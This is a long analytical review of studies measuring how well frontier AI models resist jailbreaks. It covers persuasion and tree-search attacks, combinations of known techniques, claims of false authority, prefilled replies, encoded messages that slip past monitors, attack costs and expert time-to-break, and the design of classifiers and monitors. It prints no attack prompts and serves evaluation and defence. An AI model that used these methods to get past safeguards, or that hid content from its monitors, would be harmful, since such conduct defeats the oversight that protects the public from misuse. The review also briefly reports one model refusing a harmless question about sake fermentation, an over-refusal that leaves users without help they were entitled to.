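Franco therefore recalculated the rates for non-empty replies only. Tree search then succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1, which removed most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 on this attack. Fable 5 still did much better than Opus 4.8 under persuasion, which succeeded 0.7% of the time against Fable 5, 3.1% against Opus 4.8 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's answers to persuasive prompts were almost 14 times as likely to be harmful as Fable 5's.

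Classifiers may have caused many of the empty replies that the study treats as the model declining to engage. A model that refuses because of its training normally writes a sentence or two. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, explains that the reply is empty when a classifier blocks a request before the model has written anything. Both Fable models have such classifiers. Opus 4.8 is not on the guide's list of models with them, but 9% of its replies were also empty, so there was probably another cause too.

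If classifiers did produce the empty replies, the rate over all attempts is closer to what an attacker gets from the service, since a blocked request yields nothing. The rate over non-empty replies better reflects the model's own resistance, and would matter more if Anthropic loosened the classifiers, as it has already done with some. An August update to Fable 5 cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. After such a block, a less capable model answers instead. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards also raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch.

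Counting only non-empty replies also means comparing the models on different requests. If Fable 5's classifiers stopped the most dangerous prompts, the ones that got through were easier to handle safely. This could explain part of the gap in persuasion, but probably not all of it. The published rates imply that Fable 5.1 answered about 1,500 more of the persuasion attempts than Fable 5 did, and that 564 more attempts succeeded against it. If looser blocking alone were responsible, more than a third of those extra answers would have to be harmful, compared with 0.7% of the answers Fable 5 gave. Comparing the models only on requests that both answered would settle this.

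### Whether Fable 5.1 is a regression

The main difficulty in comparing the three versions is that the attacker model changed. Franco used the open model Qwen3, with 32 billion parameters, against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Months later, he used the newer Qwen3.8, with 27 billion parameters, against Fable 5.1. A more skilful attacker would make Fable 5.1 look weaker even if its resistance had not changed.

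Franco gives three reasons why the attacker can't account for the whole gap. One is that a better attacker should raise the success rate about equally for every method, but the text reports a 16-fold gap between the Fable models for persuasion and "exactly zero" for tree search, once empty replies are excluded. The study's own table, however, shows that Fable 5.1 did somewhat worse on tree search too, with attacks succeeding 12.07% of the time, compared with 9.74% for Fable 5. That difference of 2.3 points has a margin of about ±1.2 if the attempts are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

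The premise is also doubtful. Better writing could easily matter more in one-shot persuasion, where everything depends on one message, than in tree search, where a clumsy attacker gets several tries and guidance from a scorer.

Franco's second reason is that tree search on child-safety requests succeeded less often against Fable 5.1 (5.5%) than against Fable 5 (10.2%), and a stronger attacker would not cause a drop. This is good evidence that Anthropic improved the model in that category, but it doesn't show how much the attacker affected results in the others. Finally, Franco notes that the two attackers are close in size and come from the same family, but models of similar size can differ a great deal in skill. In the control experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues, the non-reasoning attacker drew an average harm score of only 0.885 out of 5 from its targets.

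Anthropic's own tests, which did not use Franco's attackers, are better evidence of a regression. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It also accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. Over several turns it did about as well as Mythos 5. Since Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same underlying model, these results fit Franco's finding about persuasion. They also suggest that some of the persuasion successes were on requests that the model would have answered without any persuasion. However, the increase that Anthropic describes as "somewhat more often" is much smaller than the 18-fold increase implied by the raw rates of 0.42% and 7.63%.

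So Fable 5.1 is probably easier to persuade than Fable 5, but we don't know by how much. Franco acknowledges that running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would give a much better estimate, but has not done it.

Whatever its size, the change was uneven. These are success rates for tree search in four of the ten categories:

| Category | Opus 4.8 (%) | Fable 5 (%) | Fable 5.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
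| Child safety | 18.6 | 10.2 | 5.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 11.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Crime and economic harm | 11.5 | 2.9 | 11.3 |
| Information and politics | 5.4 | 7.3 | 9.7 |

Persuasion's success rate on requests about crime and economic harm rose from 0.5% against Fable 5 to 15.7% against Fable 5.1. Tree search and persuasion together succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1 on requests about psychological manipulation. A company mainly worried about hacking would still do much better with Fable 5.1 than with Opus 4.8, despite its higher overall attack success rate.

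The overall rate also covers subjects where help is often legitimate. About a fifth of the requests fall into a category that includes medical, legal and financial advice, and that category accounted for 303 of the 1,282 successes against Fable 5.1. If Anthropic meant the new model to be more forthcoming on these subjects, some of what Franco counts as lost resistance may be intended behaviour.

### Older attacks on newer models

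In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried 11 published attacks on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families. They found that success rates were generally lower for newer models, with the clearest trend within each family.

They counted an attack as successful only if the reply showed that the model had understood the harmful purpose and also answered the original question completely, a stricter standard than in many earlier studies. Their judge splits each reply into small units of meaning and bases its decision only on those relevant to the question, which should prevent an introductory refusal or a long fictional preamble from misleading it.

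To test the judge, Huang and colleagues hand-labelled 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, after removing any that contained an apology or similar refusal phrase. Only 73 of the 330 were complete answers, so most replies without a refusal were not successful jailbreaks. On this set, their judge was right 97.3% of the time, while eight existing methods scored between 29.1% and 80.9%. One of the eight caught nearly every success, but about three-quarters of the successes it reported were false. StrongREJECT, the graded benchmark, made fewer false reports but missed about three-quarters of the real successes. However, removing apologetic replies also excluded the kind that Franco found in a fifth of the sample.

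Strict scoring lowered the rates for attacks that reword a request many times, because the prompt may drift so far from the original goal that the model answers a different, harmless question. Smaller models sometimes had low rates because they could not follow the attack's instructions well enough to produce anything useful, so a low rate did not always mean that they had refused.

JailMeter and Franco's study can both be right because they hold different things constant. Huang and colleagues generated their attack prompts with two old models, Llama 2 7B and GPT-4o mini, and seem to have reused the same prompts on all 12 targets, so even attacks that normally adapt to their target were fixed in advance for most models. The falling success rates show that newer models handle known attacks better, which is consistent with Franco's near-zero rates for static templates.

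Franco's tree search instead wrote new prompts for each target, and the attacker improved between rounds. Developers can train on published attacks, but they can't collect every persuasive message that a new attacker model might write. JailMeter's trend also covers several generations of models from OpenAI and Meta, while Fable 5.1 is a single update from Anthropic. Resistance can improve over several years and still fall from one release to the next. Anthropic could accurately report that old jailbreaks no longer work on a new Claude model, even if false claims of permission work on it more often than on the previous one.

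## The cost of finding a universal jailbreak

Static templates almost never worked against Claude in Franco's study, but he tried them one at a time. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI tested combinations of known techniques. Random combinations produced dozens of universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

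FAR.AI also estimated that finding a universal jailbreak would cost an attacker about $58 for Grok, $278 for Gemini, and more than $14,200 for the other two, if one exists for them. The Grok and Gemini figures are averages of what FAR.AI actually spent. The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound and gives weaker assurance than it appears to.

### Sampling a hundred million combinations

FAR.AI collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. It adapted them because developers tend to patch the exact wording of widely shared prompts. Twenty-three of the techniques can carry a harmful request by themselves, for example by placing it inside a fiction. The other 44 modify such an attack, for instance by encoding the text or adding a fixed follow-up message. Together, the techniques allow more than 100 million valid variants.

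FAR.AI ran 1,500 static attacks. A program drew 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced tester put together the other 500 from techniques that tend to work in practice.

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests with no stated purpose, and the other half openly stated a harmful purpose. A variant counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one domain. To save money, FAR.AI tried each variant on 8 requests per domain, then on 24 others. It ran all 72 only if the variant had succeeded at least half the time at each earlier stage.

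A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each reply complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of a checklist of harmful details it contained. FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 replies to check this judge, and found that it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe replies and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. These figures slightly understate the judge's errors, because staff re-examined only the replies on which they and the judge had disagreed, which could only raise the agreement.

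These misses make the 75% threshold stricter. If the judge missed harmful replies at the same rate for every variant, one that worked on 75% of requests would score about 58%, and a variant would have to work on about 98% to score 75%. In biology, where the judge missed a third of the harmful replies, even a variant that always worked would score only 67% and fail. The misses can't have been that even, because ten variants passed in biology against the earlier Grok 4.3. But FAR.AI probably undercounted universal jailbreaks, especially in biology.

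### Which models broke, and where

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random variants | Universal among 500 expert-guided variants | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The tester's experience raised the share of universal variants from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. The expert-guided variants mainly exploited the same weaknesses as the random ones, but more effectively. Both kinds did best on nearly the same pairings of model and domain, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave said that almost none of the techniques work in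 isolation, and that many of the most effective resemble social engineering more than anything technical.

The combinations caused most of the failures. When FAR.AI sent each request ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 technical requests at least once, and no other model answered more than one. None of the four models answered any request that stated its harmful purpose. According to Gleave, however, these openly harmful requests were barely harder to jailbreak than the technical ones.

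FAR.AI also recorded how often each provider's system blocked a plain request before the model wrote anything. The table averages the two kinds of request.

| Subject of the request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
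| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

Biology is the only domain where Gemini and Grok blocked most plain requests, and the only one where random search found no universal jailbreak for either. This suggests that filters on incoming requests accounted for much of the resistance there. Other defences can also work, since GPT-5.6 Sol blocked almost nothing at this stage in chemistry and still resisted every variant.

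Google and xAI protected only biology, although they evidently know how to protect a domain. According to Gleave, developers started with biology, where their voluntary commitments were focused, and safeguards take about a year to become ready for use. Biology also has a clearer line between harmless and harmful requests. In chemistry, the sensitive knowledge is mostly about manufacturing, which overlaps with ordinary industry. In computer security, malicious code can look much like legitimate system software.

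### From a count to a price

The costs of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are what FAR.AI spent on random search against each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on multi-turn attacks, gives the general formula, in which the cost per success is the average spent per attack divided by the success rate. FAR.AI's figures imply that it spent about $3.65 per variant on Grok ($3.65 ÷ 0.063 = $58) and about $5.00 per variant on Gemini ($5.00 ÷ 0.018 = $278).

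Gemini therefore cost 4.8 times as much to jailbreak, although random variants were only 3.5 times less likely to work on it. The rest of the gap comes from the higher cost of testing each variant, which depends on the provider's prices and the length of the replies. If xAI halved its prices, the cost of jailbreaking Grok would halve even if its safeguards stayed the same.

An attacker also needs only one universal jailbreak, not 63. In an appendix, FAR.AI estimates the cost for someone who tries candidates in random order and stops at the first that works. This attacker tests each candidate on 8 requests and discards it if fewer than half succeed. The survivors face a test of 103 requests in total, a number chosen so that the test can usually tell a candidate that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The estimated cost is

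*c* × (8 + 95*s*) × *n* × *r*,

where *c* is the price of one attempt, *s* is the share of candidates that survive the first test, *n* is the average number of candidates tried before one passes both tests, and *r* is a correction for near-duplicates.

Suppose each attempt costs 20 cents, 5% of candidates pass the first test, one in 50 passes both, and there are no near-duplicates. The attacker makes 12.75 attempts per candidate on average, or about 638 in all, and spends about $128. Giving every candidate the full test would take 5,150 attempts and cost $1,030.

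By this method, a universal jailbreak outside biology costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. Without the quick first test, the ranges are $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The ranking of models stayed the same under every set of assumptions FAR.AI tried, but the ranking of domains is less stable. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists computer security as Grok's cheapest domain, at $24, which is a plain average. The appendix lists it as the most expensive of Grok's four broken domains, at $206.

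The correction for near-duplicates is questionable. It raises the estimated cost when the successful candidates resemble one another, because it treats ten versions of one idea as a single weakness. That matters to a developer deciding what to fix, but someone drawing candidates at random is as likely to hit one of ten similar jailbreaks as one of ten different ones, so similarity shouldn't raise the estimate.

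The estimates also assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they leave out the work of building it. FAR.AI recommends using them to compare models, not as absolute prices. The estimates don't include the cost of getting caught either, although hundreds of harmful requests from one account are easy to notice. Gleave considers account bans a weak deterrent for now, because resellers make it cheap to get another account, and suggests requiring a minimum deposit.

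### What zero findings prove

If a share *p* of all variants were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in *n* random draws would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 1,000 draws, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. More generally, the 95% upper bound on *p* after *n* draws without a success is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

We can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the variants are universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5, and the same goes for GPT-5.6 Sol. But there are 100 million variants, so the finding is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks for each model.

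The bound applies to variants drawn the way FAR.AI drew them, with the 23 basic attacks about equally represented, so the 300,000 is only a rough figure. It also covers only successes the judge would recognise. The 600 replies staff labelled came from earlier Claude and GPT models as well as Gemini and Grok, but after the review, none of the Claude or GPT replies counted as a jailbreak. FAR.AI therefore could not measure how often its judge misses a harmful reply from those two families.

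The 500 expert-guided variants were not a random sample, so they can't simply be added to the 1,000 random ones. But against Grok they were 12 times as likely as random variants to be universal, so finding none for Claude or GPT suggests that even a skilled person would not quickly find one among these combinations.

FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200 relies on the same rule. If 0.3% of candidates worked, an attacker would try about 334 on average before finding one. At 103 requests per candidate, that makes about 34,400 requests, so $14,200 works out at 41 cents per request. The calculation bounds the average cost, so it doesn't support FAR.AI's interpretation that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker would almost certainly have to spend at least this much. At a rate of 0.3%, about one attacker in eleven would succeed within the first 33 candidates, for at most a tenth of the average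 cost.

The figure also seems to assume that every candidate gets the full test. FAR.AI reports the same $14,200 whether or not the attacker uses the quick first test, but by its own formula the two costs should differ greatly. If almost no candidates pass the first test, an attacker who uses it makes about 8 attempts per candidate instead of 103, which would lower the bound to roughly $1,100. FAR.AI also reports $14,200 for Grok and Gemini in biology, although the four models' prices differ, so it probably applied one common limit. The headline claim that the cost of breaking a model varies by more than a hundredfold is therefore less certain than the counts it is based on. Finding 63 universal jailbreaks for one model and none for another with the same 1,000 variants is strong evidence of a real difference.

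The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of adaptive attacks. FAR.AI left them out because a separate search for each variant and request would have cost too much. It acknowledges that they can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress, and the launch post calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Franco's tree search, which is adaptive, succeeded on 5.02% of requests against the same Claude Fable 5, though on a much wider range of subjects. Gleave expects a determined expert to need weeks to break the best-defended models, and government testers also use the time needed as a measure.

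### The Minimal Standard

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires that attackers can't reliably get harmful help in the five domains by using any of these known techniques or an easily found combination of them. Passing doesn't make a model secure, but failing is a reasonable basis for criticism. It means people can break the model with attacks that other developers already stop, and Anthropic and OpenAI have shown that a commercial product can meet the standard.

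FAR.AI recommends several layers of defence, including filters that can read common encodings and consider the whole conversation. If Gleave could have only one layer, he would force the model to reason before answering and have a monitor read the transcript. In his experience, a jailbroken model usually still writes openly in its reasoning about the harm it is going to do.

The standard has two weaknesses as a target. Developers can ask FAR.AI for the unredacted report and train against the 67 techniques, so a future pass could mean only that a model resists those techniques. FAR.AI plans to revise the list, which would help. The standard also sets no limit on over-refusal, and neither do Cisco's proposals. Fable 5 blocked every plain harmful request in the test, but Gleave says it also treated his question about how sake ferments as a biology risk and passed him to a less capable model.

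### Changes between versions

FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 in the week of June 29 and Grok 4.5 two weeks later. It used the same pool of attacks for both, which makes the comparison cleaner than Franco's, where the attacker changed between versions. The number of expert-guided universal jailbreaks in biology fell from ten for Grok 4.3 to zero for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the number stayed about the same or rose, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5.

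xAI seems to have strengthened one domain and left the others unchanged. But counting variants above a threshold can exaggerate a change, because a variant whose success rate falls from 76% to 74% is no longer counted. Publishing the average success rate in biology for both versions would show how large the improvement was.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, also had no universal jailbreaks. Without harder attacks, the leaderboard therefore can't show whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards got better or worse between versions.

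A jailbreak made for one version of a model can still work on the next. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download. The model refused every plain request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. But a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on 100% of requests.

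Two other attacks, one using a false claim of authority and the other writing the start of the model's reply for it, each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The testers estimated that an attacker would need about 15 minutes for the public jailbreak, 45 for the claim of authority and 150 for the prewritten reply. V4-Pro would have received a perfect score on a test that used only plain requests.

JailMeter found that newer models generally resist older attacks better, but this doesn't hold for every developer. DeepSeek could add filters to its own service, but it can't repair the copies people have already downloaded. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken V4-Pro to help write the harmful requests for its leaderboard. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading downloadable model. The leaderboard's first edition leaves out such models while FAR.AI works out a fair standard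 for them.

Developers have since replaced some of the models that FAR.AI tested in July. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security startup Gray Swan, has results for newer ones. In November 2026 it reported failure rates of 5.7% on chemical weapons and 6.2% on biological weapons for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% on chemical weapons for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Each rate is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, across both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. The rates don't show whether any one method works on most requests, so we can't tell from them whether Gemini has become harder to break since July.

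### Cost or percentages

Suppose one model gives harmful help on the first try and another refuses nine times before complying on the tenth. If testers allow ten tries, both have a failure rate of 100%. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that testers should also measure the attacker's effort. Computer security specialists have long judged a system by how much work it takes to break, since almost any system can be broken eventually.

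*Fair ASR* (2026) points out that many published comparisons let each attack keep its original search settings, and proposes giving all attacks the same number of calls to the target model. But one try can take far more computation than another, so Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the computation used by the target, the attacker and the judge, and plot the share of successful requests against the total. They also report how much computation an attack needs for half of the requests to succeed.

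The researchers tested ten small open models with three kinds of attack, allowing up to ten steps per request. The table compares the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models tested, which have 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It gives computation in trillions of operations.

| Attack | Success rate, small model | Success rate, large model | Computation for 50% success, small model | Computation for 50% success, large model |
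|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 99% | 94% | 8.2 | 22.8 |
| Rewriting by another model | 99% | 97% | 15.5 | 38.9 |
| Search using the model's internals | 99% | 73% | 20.0 | 399.7 |

Templates succeed only slightly less often against the large model than against the small one, but breaking the large model takes almost three times as much computation with templates and 20 times as much with a search of its internals. However, a larger model takes more computation to run whether or not it resists attacks. The large model is about 15 times the size of the small one, and running the target accounts for nearly all the computation in the internal search. Most of the 20-fold increase therefore comes from the model's size, and only a factor of about 1.3 comes from the search needing more steps.

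The curves are more useful for comparing models of equal size. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B and a version with extra safety training. When another model rewrote the prompts, the original was harder to break than the safety-trained version at low budgets but easier at high ones. A failure rate at any single budget would not have shown this reversal. The extra training also made the model more vulnerable to the search of its internals, raising the success rate from 36% to 67%, probably because the training had used only natural-language prompts.

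Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test leading commercial models, so these results don't establish how computation relates to safety on them. Attackers on those models pay for tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) rather than directly for computation, so FAR.AI's dollar figures are closer to what an attacker would care about. Unlike a failure rate, however, those figures change with every price cut.

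Whether a cost deters an attacker also depends on what the attacker can afford. A price of $14,200 might deter a curious teenager, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could easily pay it. Developers and testers would do best to publish the success rate, the number of attempts and the price per attempt separately, so that readers can work out the cost for the attacker they are worried about and recalculate it when prices fall.

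## UK government tests of how long safeguards hold

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak, whereas FAR.AI estimated what one costs in money. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests on more than 30 leading AI systems. The institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they attacked, but the time an expert needed rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two systems released six months apart.

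UK AISI passes its findings to developers, who use them to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). UK AISI's testing has therefore contributed to some of the progress it reports.

### Expert time as a measure

The test measures how long the expert takes to find one attack that works across a range of harmful requests. For the two systems above, the attack had to make the model comply with a high share of the biological misuse requests it was trained to refuse. UK AISI notes that compliance alone doesn't show that an answer is accurate or that a novice could use it. Other timings in the same chapter use a stricter standard, which requires answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. UK AISI doesn't publish a percentage for either standard, so its universal jailbreaks aren't directly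 comparable to FAR.AI's, which had to work on 75% of the requests in a domain.

If testers break every system, the time they need can show progress that a yes-or-no result would miss. Timing an expert also covers adaptive and newly invented attacks, which FAR.AI's leaderboard left out. However, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (its simulated attackers), called time a "pretty rough metric" in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025).

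How long a safeguard holds in these tests depends on what the expert knows and can see. OpenAI has given UK AISI's testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections so the testers could probe others separately. An equally skilled outsider would have none of this help and would risk losing their account, so they would probably need longer. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer.

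### What two systems can show

Seven hours is 42 times as long as ten minutes, which UK AISI rounds to 40. It reports one time for each system, so the ratio is very uncertain. If an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of work, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two average times, based on one timed attack per system, runs from the observed ratio divided by 39 to the observed ratio multiplied by 39. For a ratio of 42, the interval is about 1.1 to 1,600. Ten independent attacks on each system would reduce the factor of 39 to about 2.5.

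The real attacks don't fit this model well, because the expert broke the earlier system with a public jailbreak that the team already knew. The kind of attack is therefore more informative than the ratio. Breaking the later system required a new attack, and that would be an improvement regardless of how long the attack took to develop.

It is less clear that the improvement came with time. UK AISI doesn't name the systems or state whether one company made both. Davies's talk gives two other comparisons, which show large differences between companies and between subjects:

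| What differs | Easier case | Harder case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biology | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
| One system, other harmful requests or biology | 10 minutes | 5 hours | about 30 |
| Recent systems from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours | about 10 |

If the two systems in the first row came from different companies, much of the 40-fold gap could come from differences between those companies. UK AISI also chose this pair to illustrate progress in one of the most heavily defended subjects. The comparison shows what a well-protected system had achieved by 2025, but gives little idea of how a typical one performed.

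Davies says that his team also develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defences improve. They might therefore break the same system faster a year later, so safeguards could have improved even if the time needed to break them stayed level over two years.

### Results from 2026

UK AISI had not listed a second edition of the Trends Report by late November 2026, so the newer results are spread across separate sources. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in May the red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours. Davies had reported that getting one model to answer harmful requests outside biology took about ten minutes in 2025. The longer time would make sense if developers have since extended their stronger safeguards to computer security, though the models and the testers' access may have differed.

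OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.6 that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, without seeming to reduce the model's ability. The testers could again read the monitor's reasoning and immediately see what the classifiers had flagged. OpenAI worked to fix each reported jailbreak before launch, but UK AISI expects further testing to reveal similar ones.

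GPT-5.6 Sol is also one of the two models that resisted every attack in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. This doesn't conflict with UK AISI's results, because a model can resist known attacks and still fail within a day against a specialist devising new ones. FAR.AI ran fixed combinations of known techniques against the finished product, whereas UK AISI's experts used inside information to devise new attacks while OpenAI was still making repairs.

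Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, may be harder to break. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refused 98.2% of a fixed set of attack prompts about the most severe biological risks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3%. The gap overstates the improvement, because attacker models had written the prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so Sol was almost certain to do badly. However, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra's high refusal rate can't be due only to recognising attacks it was trained on.

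Four private red-teaming organisations also tested Astra and received feedback from each stage of its safeguards. None found a jailbreak that both got past the safeguards and left the model able to do the harmful work. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and the company added safeguards against them. The card's account of jailbreak testing includes no round by UK AISI, so it isn't evidence that the institute would have failed to break Astra.

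### Why attacks now take longer

UK AISI attributes the progress to better safety training, real-time monitoring and faster fixes. One such training method, which OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

The monitoring consists of classifiers. Like Anthropic's, OpenAI's system for GPT-5.6 has a fast stage followed by a slower one. The first picks out messages about biology or computer security, and the second, a reasoning model, decides whether to block the reply. For higher-risk uses, other classifiers read the main model's internal activity while it writes. If the activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply until a separate check finishes.

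Several imperfect layers of safeguards can be much stronger than one. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol answered about 5.7% of severe biology requests unsafely, and the monitoring system missed about 5.2% of high-risk biology cases. If both figures applied to the same requests and the errors were independent, about 0.3% of the requests would get past both layers (0.057 × 0.052).

OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to make their errors less alike. But attackers look for wording that defeats both layers, and once they find it, it may work nearly every time. The 0.3% figure therefore describes ordinary harmful requests better than a skilled attacker's.

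Layered safeguards also protect against a developer's own mistakes. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version of the model, tested with its biology classifiers switched off, rarely refused one set of harmful requests, unlike earlier OpenAI models tested the same way. With all its safeguards on, the system consistently refused those requests, so testing only the full system would have missed the regression. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the set even without the classifiers.

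Repairs can stop a particular jailbreak without preventing new ones. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. With the safeguards active, the best attack it found completed 10.0% of a set of hacking tasks. After further work on the safeguards, that attack completed none. However, UK AISI kept finding new universal jailbreaks in the same model after each round of repairs.

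### Why progress is uneven

UK AISI thinks the differences between companies come mostly from how much effort each puts into building and testing safeguards, and from which systems it gives the best ones. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still work on some recent systems.

Safeguards also differ between subjects partly for a technical reason, because a classifier built for biology doesn't automatically cover other subjects. On OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. Coverage can have gaps even within one subject. UK AISI found that some systems answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak but refused others of the same type.

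Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to protect, partly because users can easily remove the trained refusals. According to the summary of Davies's talk, they are 15 times easier to break than closed models. UK AISI found that breaking open-weight models took about as long as breaking the less protected closed ones, so a company that neglects safeguards loses most of the advantage of keeping its model closed.

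### Capable models are not much harder to break

UK AISI found only a weak relationship between models' capability and their resistance to attack. It used data from a public competition, run with Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI agents. It compared each model's resistance to a selection of those attacks with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The R² was 0.097, which means that a straight line based on the GPQA scores accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance.

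Davies describes a slight positive trend, so the R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. Capability might therefore help a little, but the trend could also arise because the companies with the most capable models tend to spend more on safeguards. Either way, it is far too weak for a buyer to assume that a more capable model is secure. The competition covered attacks on agents, and the relationship could be different for chatbots.

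Greater capability can even help the attacker. If the main model understands an unusual language or code and the cheaper model monitoring it does not, the attacker and the main model can exchange harmful content that the monitor can't read. Until recently, attackers who used such codes seemed to get worse answers.

### Whether a jailbreak makes the answers worse

Researchers call the drop in a model's performance under a jailbreak the jailbreak tax. A model that has to decode a message, keep up a role or follow pages of instructions has less capacity left for the question, so it may comply but give an answer of little use. If the tax were large, developers could worry less about elaborate jailbreaks.

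In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a study for Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance five Claude models lose when jailbroken (the "jailbreak tax"). They used 28 jailbreaks, most of them developed by experienced testers attacking real safeguards. Nineteen encode the request and the answer, and the rest use methods such as role-play. In place of harmful questions, the researchers used five multiple-choice tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning, mainly in biology. For each jailbreak, they asked the questions in ten different ways and counted the best score, to imitate a persistent attacker.

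Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score when jailbroken. Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning at maximum effort, lost 7.7%. Even with a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 did better on every test than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without one. Much of the difference arose because stronger models could read codes that Haiku could not. With jailbreaks that used no code, every model above Haiku lost less than a tenth of its score.

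These percentages somewhat understate the loss, because a model that only guessed would still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. If a score falls from 80% to 74%, the relative loss is 7.5%, but the model has lost about 11% of its score above the 25% expected from guessing.

The tax was higher for tasks that need more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary experiment with a version of Opus 4.6 that had no refusal training, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance on a longer agentic task by 40%. So complicated jailbreaks may still hinder people who want a model to do long tasks.

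However, some jailbreaks only slightly reduce a model's performance, and an attacker can choose those. When OpenAI let its best universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 run without any blocking, the model completed 83.0% of a set of long hacking tasks, compared with 83.6% normally. In biology, Zhu and colleagues found that an automated attack UK AISI had announced in February 2026 passed Anthropic's classifiers on at least 23 of 25 harmful prompts and lowered the model's score by less than 5%. Most of the other jailbreaks almost never passed the current classifier, so the classifiers do narrow an attacker's choice.

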